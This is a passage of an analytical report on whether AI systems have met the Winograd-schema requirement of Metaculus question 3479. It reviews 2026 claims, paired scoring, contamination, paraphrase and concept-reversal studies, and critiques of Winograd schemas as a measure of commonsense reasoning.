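Two general-purpose models have also passed 90% on a similar test in Chinese. LLM Stats' *CLUEWSC* lists Moonshot's Kimi-k1.5 at 91.4% and DeepSeek-V3 at 90.9%. These scores add little evidence that a system has met the Metaculus criterion, because the questions, taken from Chinese literature, ask whether a pronoun and a noun refer to the same thing and lack the paired design of a Winograd schema. The list also has Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 at 48.6%, close to chance, so the developers may not all have tested in the same way.

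### Claims that AI has met the criterion

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted a tally of question 3479 in which AI had met three of the four requirements, all but the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd criterion and GPT-4 with the SAT.

GPT-3's published scores are below 90%, contrary to the claim about it. It scored 88.3% on WSC273, which is 241 correct answers, five short of the threshold. It scored 77.7% on the WinoGrande development set, more than 150 answers short. Coming so close on WSC273 without fine-tuning was remarkable, and may be why people remember GPT-3 as the model that solved the challenge.

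The tally also credits three different models, while Anthony requires a single unified system. This is easier to fix, because GPT-4o passed comfortably on the expert-written sentences. Mollick could have named a later model and been right on the loose reading. His broader point, that the Winograd criterion no longer keeps the question from resolving, doesn't depend on GPT-3. A month later, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) repeated the three credits, this time with Mollick citing a post by Stefan Schubert, but it gave no new score for GPT-3.

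Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, was more careful. He wrote in his online notes that he was "pretty confident" a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could meet every requirement except the Atari game. This prediction is reasonable for the Winograd criterion, since GPT-4 had already scored 87.5% and weaker models had passed 90% after fine-tuning. He also had one model in mind for all three tasks, which fits the requirement for a unified system better than Mollick's tally does.

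There is no sign that Metaculus has ruled on any of these claims.

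## Whether a score of 90% shows commonsense reasoning

The Winograd criterion requires only a score. The challenge's designers had argued that no machine could do well on it without common sense, so a score seemed a good stand-in. Two of those designers now reject that argument. This doesn't change how question 3479 resolves, but a positive resolution would be weaker evidence of common sense than it once seemed.

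### The original argument and the early warnings

Davis and colleagues set out the argument in 2012, using Winograd's sentence about the councillors and the demonstrators. The reader has to know which group is likely to fear violence and which to advocate it, because that information isn't in the sentence. They wrote that using such knowledge is what people informally call thinking. They found it "wildly implausible" that some statistical property of the words "feared" and "advocated" would switch the answer in the right direction.

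This is a plausible account of how people read the sentence. It applies to machines only if we also assume that a machine giving the same answers must reach them in a similar way. Davis and colleagues were more cautious about a rival test, the captcha, in which a website visitor reads distorted digits. They pointed out that a program might match people after learning from an enormous database of digits. They also said the task may be too narrow to support a general conclusion, and critics later raised much the same objections to schemas.

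On 5 February 2011, before the challenge had properly begun, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict that clever engineers would find brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Vid Kocijan and colleagues quote the email and recall similar warnings, including one from the language researcher Ed Hovy, who thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could beat the test. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system that scored 72.5% in May 2019.

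Kocijan and colleagues conclude that these critics were right. That conclusion is fair for the fine-tuned systems of 2019 to 2022, but less clearly so for GPT-4o, because Hofstadter expected a specialised trick and OpenAI did not build GPT-4o specifically to resolve pronouns.

### Why two of the designers changed their minds

"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", which Davis and Morgenstern wrote with Kocijan and colleagues, concludes that the challenge achieved two of its three aims. People find the questions easy and the answers are simple to mark, but the test doesn't adequately measure commonsense reasoning. The paper explains that schemas were a proxy for a much larger ability. The challenge's designers, who included Davis and Morgenstern, had assumed that a system that solved schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense, and even that it could act intelligently. The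 paper calls both assumptions false.

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that a high score shows commonsense reasoning, mainly because people and computers can do the same task by different methods. Language models trained on very large amounts of text resolve pronouns well, but they saw little evidence that these models reason with common sense consistently.

They also think the questions cover too little. Only one schema deals with what people believe about other people's beliefs. None raises an ethical issue, and hardly any draw on practical crafts such as knitting.

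The knowledge might also not transfer to other tasks. The fact that a large object won't fit in a small container applies equally to reading about a trophy, watching a film of someone packing and programming a robot to load boxes. But a model fine-tuned on pronouns might be able to use that fact only to work out what a pronoun refers to.

These remarks date from January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. Kocijan and colleagues could then point to language models that gave nonsensical answers, and others that chose the right noun but couldn't pick the right explanation for it. Two years later, most of the general-purpose models that Vendrow and colleagues tested passed 90% on the expert-written sentences. This weakens the worry about transfer, since these models also do many other things. The complaint about coverage is as strong as before because the sentences haven't changed.

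### Scoring twins together

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that higher scores on Winograd schemas reflected better common sense: lax scoring, cues in the sentences, and knowledge that models pick up from the fine-tuning data. As evidence of cues, they showed that a model beat chance on sentences altered so that a person could not answer them.

By lax scoring they meant that the usual method marks each twin separately. They gave a point only when a model got both twins right. If *a* is the share of single sentences a system answers correctly, the share of pairs it gets fully right, *p*, must satisfy:

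2*a* − 1 ≤ *p* ≤ *a*

A system that scores 90% on 100 pairs of sentences makes 20 errors in 200 sentences. It gets 80 pairs fully correct if each error falls in a different pair, and 90 if the errors fall on both sentences of 10 pairs. A score of 90% on single sentences can therefore mean anything from 80% to 90% on pairs. Guessing gets half the sentences right on average but only a quarter of the pairs, and a rule that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences gets no pairs right.

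The fine-tuned RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues tested got 89.7% of the sentences in WSC273 right, but it got both sentences right in only 79.4% of the pairs. Across the 136 pairs, it got 28 sentences wrong and failed 28 pairs, so each failed pair had exactly one wrong sentence. This means the model chose the same noun for both sentences in about a fifth of the pairs, even though the key word had changed. On WinoGrande, it got only 58.5% of the complete pairs right.

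Anthony's wording doesn't require joint scoring, but the best general models would pass even with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three errors on Vendrow and colleagues' 195 questions, which must include at least 58 complete pairs. Three errors can affect at most three pairs, so the model answered both questions correctly in at least 94% of the pairs.

### What fine-tuning adds

Elazar and colleagues use steel as an example of the third problem. One of WinoGrande's training questions implies that steel is harder than wood. In WSC273, a ball crashes through a table because "it" is made of steel. A model that learns this fact from the first question may appear to have common sense on the second, even though it has learned nothing about styrofoam or any other material. No training set could list all such facts, so Elazar and colleagues argue that a model should learn most of them elsewhere and learn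 only the format from fine-tuning.

To test models before fine-tuning, Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and blanked out the word that differs between twin sentences. The model then had to choose "large" or "small" to complete "because the trophy is too (blank)". The best model, a version of Google's ALBERT, got 58.7% of the WinoGrande sentences right and got both sentences right in 20.8% of the pairs, the second of which is worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that the models had gained no commonsense reasoning before fine-tuning.

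That conclusion is too strong. The same model got 57.6% of the pairs in WSC273 right, more than twice the chance rate, and still got 54.8% after the removal of the 37 sentences that word association can solve. Elazar and colleagues attribute the remaining performance above chance to subtler cues. They may be right, but they didn't show that cues explain a gap that large. The analysis also doesn't cover later models that succeed without fine-tuning, as Kocijan and colleagues note.

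They recommend using WinoGrande for testing, not training. A judge who followed this advice would exclude UNICORN and ST-MoE-32B, the two systems with the clearest WinoGrande scores above 90%.

### Contamination

In 2012 Davis and colleagues claimed that a large collection of text wouldn't help a machine much with Winograd schemas, as long as the answers weren't on the web, but the sentences have been online for years.

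Gevers and colleagues cite earlier work that found 58.2% of the WSC sentences in RedPajama, a public reconstruction of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA models. The Pile, another large public collection, contains about 30%. Gevers and colleagues searched both collections for WinoGrande's 1,267 development questions and found far fewer matches, with 22 (1.7%) in RedPajama and none in the Pile. Most of the 22 came from academic papers that quoted them as examples.

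This matters for the Winograd criterion because the best evidence that general-purpose models pass 90% comes from the original Winograd sentences, which are more contaminated than WinoGrande. A high score on WinoGrande would be harder to dismiss as memorization. Even for WinoGrande, though, a search for exact matches misses reworded copies and can't cover the private data that companies use in later stages of training.

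### Paraphrased questions

If a model understands a sentence, it should also understand a paraphrase. Gevers and colleagues tested this in 2025 by rewriting WinoGrande's development questions so that the blank came at the end. The trophy sentence, for example, might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too large is the (blank)." Five language models suggested paraphrases, and the researchers picked the best one for each question and corrected 433 by hand. Three of the researchers then checked a sample of 100, and at least two accepted 97.

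All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the paraphrases, by 6 to 12 points. LLaMA 2 70B, the best of them, fell from 78% to 70%. The researchers also paraphrased 100 of the original expert-written sentences. These are some of the results, including three older models whose training data they could examine:

| Model | WinoGrande development set | Paraphrased | 100 WSC sentences | Paraphrased |
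|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% | 70% | 88% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% | 86% | 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% | 82% | 58% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 77% | 67% | 91% | 68% |
| LLaMA 1 30B | 76% | 64% | 92% | 62% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 52% | 79% | 49% |

Memorisation explains little of the drop on WinoGrande. Gevers and colleagues found no significant sign that the LLaMA 1 models did better on the 22 questions in RedPajama than on the rest. A real effect could easily go undetected with so few questions, but it could not be large, because even getting all 22 right from memory would have added at most 1.7 points to a model's score. The LLaMA 1 models' scores fell by 10 to 12 points. Models also did worse on paraphrases of 100 questions from the test set, whose answers are private.

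The experiment is seriously flawed because, as Gevers and colleagues acknowledge, they changed the scoring along with the wording. For the original questions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words after the blank. For the paraphrases, where nothing follows the blank, they compared the probabilities of the two nouns. The second method puts long or unusual nouns at a disadvantage, whatever the sentence means. Some of the paraphrases are also stilted. The results therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from poor understanding.

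LLaMA 1 30B's score fell 12 points on WinoGrande and 30 on the sample of expert-written WSC sentences. The scoring changed in the same way for both, so something else must account for most of the difference between the two drops. The most likely cause is that the model had memorized the famous WSC sentences. It would have met the 90% threshold on the sample's original wording, but it answered only about 60% of the paraphrases correctly.

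But no model in the study scored near 90% on WinoGrande, and all of them predate the systems a judge would consider now. A current model that wrote out its answers might lose no accuracy on the same paraphrases.

### Misleading nouns

*Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses questions designed to mislead models, rather than just reworded ones. In one original schema, a man couldn't lift his son because "he" was so weak or, in the other version, so heavy. The paper replaces the man with a bodybuilder and the son with a frail senior. In the "weak" version, "he" still refers to the person who couldn't lift the other, but the word "weak" now suggests the senior.

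The researchers looked for nouns that made Flan-T5, a Google model, answer wrongly, and could make 101 of the 273 original sentences harder in this way. Language models then wrote more examples, which experts checked. The table shows how the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did on single sentences and on complete pairs.

| Test | No solved example: sentences | Pairs | One solved example: sentences | Pairs |
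|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 85.9% | 80.9% | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| Reversed, written by people | 53.9% | 37.3% | 76.5% | 68.6% |
| Reversed, written by models | 54.6% | 28.3% | 74.6% | 60.9% |

A model that scored above 90% on the original sentences lost about 15 points when the nouns suggested the wrong answer. Han and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the originals, but their results suggest that distraction by the nouns explains at least part of the drop. A single solved example raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the human-written set by more than 22 points, and one example can't supply the missing knowledge for a hundred sentences about different things. Replacing the nouns with neutral labels such as "PersonX" also helped. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.4% with this method, against 64.7% with one ordinary solved example, though worked examples of step-by-step reasoning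 raised its score almost as high.

Some of the drop may also come from odd sentences. A person might also hesitate over a sentence saying that a bodybuilder failed to lift a frail old man because the bodybuilder was weak. The original rules required both sentences in a pair to sound natural.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how far the best models of 2026 can be misled. But the weakness persisted in January 2025, when most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested failed on the sentence about the coffee and the pen.

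### From schemas to ordinary language

Schemas may not even be a good proxy for understanding pronouns. Researchers usually assume that they are harder than ordinary text, so a system that does better on them should do better elsewhere. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, state the assumption formally. If *U*(*θ*, *C*) is the score of system *θ* on a challenge set *C*, and *D* is another dataset for the same task, then for any two systems *θ* and *φ*:

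*U*(*θ*, *C*) > *U*(*φ*, *C*) ⟹ *U*(*θ*, *D*) > *U*(*φ*, *D*)

They tested the assumption on eleven datasets. Five resembled the Winograd challenge, and six used pronouns from existing texts such as news, conversations and fiction. The assumption failed because Llama models were more accurate than Maverick, a specialised program for working out which expressions refer to the same thing, on the Winograd challenge but less accurate on some of the pronouns from existing texts.

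Maverick's developers had trained it on one of those collections, which gave it an advantage there, but Porada and Cheung found the same pattern on collections with other annotation rules. The result is about how the systems rank, so it doesn't show that the Llama models were bad at ordinary pronouns, but it undermines the idea that a system that solves the hard cases can also solve the easy ones.

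Browning and LeCun (2023) argue in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* that resolving ambiguous sentences looked like a test of common sense only because of an older theory, associated with early symbolic AI, of how understanding language relates to knowing about the world. Without that theory, they argue, the schemas test only competence in language. They expect any test in words to have the same limitation.

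Browning and LeCun's position is more radical than that of Kocijan and colleagues, who would replace schemas with harder language tasks, such as free-form questions about a long document or an interactive interview. If Browning and LeCun are right, a better set of sentences would not fix the Winograd criterion, and the Turing test in question 3479 has the same defect. Their argument depends on the claim that a system can know how people talk about trophies and suitcases without knowing how those objects behave. This is clearly possible for a single familiar sentence, but it is harder to believe of a system that gives correct answers about thousands of unfamiliar situations, even if it gives them all in words.

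### What forecasters say about the question

Forecasters who discuss question 3479 online disagree about how to treat a test that may not measure what the question's title describes. Some insist that the question is literally about when a system will meet four listed requirements, and that anyone who predicts "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by intuition is answering a different question. On this view, doubts about common sense are irrelevant to the Winograd criterion, because all that matters is whether a system scores 90%.

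Others think the question is badly chosen. All its tasks are short, so a system might pass every one and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. They also suspect that many users forecast their own idea of AGI without checking the requirements. One forecaster replied that most Metaculus users are used to noticing where a question's wording differs from its intent. The median forecast doesn't show what each person had in mind, so it can't resolve this disagreement.

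Conversely, a very capable system might never resolve the question. Its developer might train it to refuse certain requests, which would reveal it as an AI in a Turing test, or might not disclose how many SAT exams were in its training data.

The two positions are compatible, because the literal reading determines how a judge should rule and the criticism is about whether that ruling will mean much. The criticism is largely correct for the Winograd criterion, since a person answers each question in seconds and a score is no evidence of whether a system can complete long projects.

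### Why a high score still means something

The criticisms show that a score of 90% is weak evidence of general common sense, but it is still evidence. The cues that researchers have measured don't bring a model close to 90%. When Elazar and colleagues tested for cues using damaged sentences, their model scored at most 65%. Memorization could account for much of the difference on the original sentences but little of it on WinoGrande. If a current general-purpose model reached 90% on WinoGrande without fine-tuning, it would be difficult to attribute that score to cues and memorization alone.

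The reversed schemas, which Han and colleagues designed to expose shallow reasoning, also offer some support. A program that relied only on word association should do worse than chance on them, because the associations favour the wrong noun. Given one solved example, GPT-4 Turbo got both sentences right in 68.6% of the human-written pairs, while guessing would get both right in 25%. It was easier to distract than a person should be, but it was clearly using the relation between the two people in the sentence.

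Kocijan and colleagues think it possible, "perhaps even likely", that language models able to solve the existing schemas would also solve new ones in areas the collection leaves out. That would answer part of their complaint about coverage, but it would not make the models reliable. A system that scores exactly 90% gets one in ten of these questions wrong, and the designers chose them because people find them easy.
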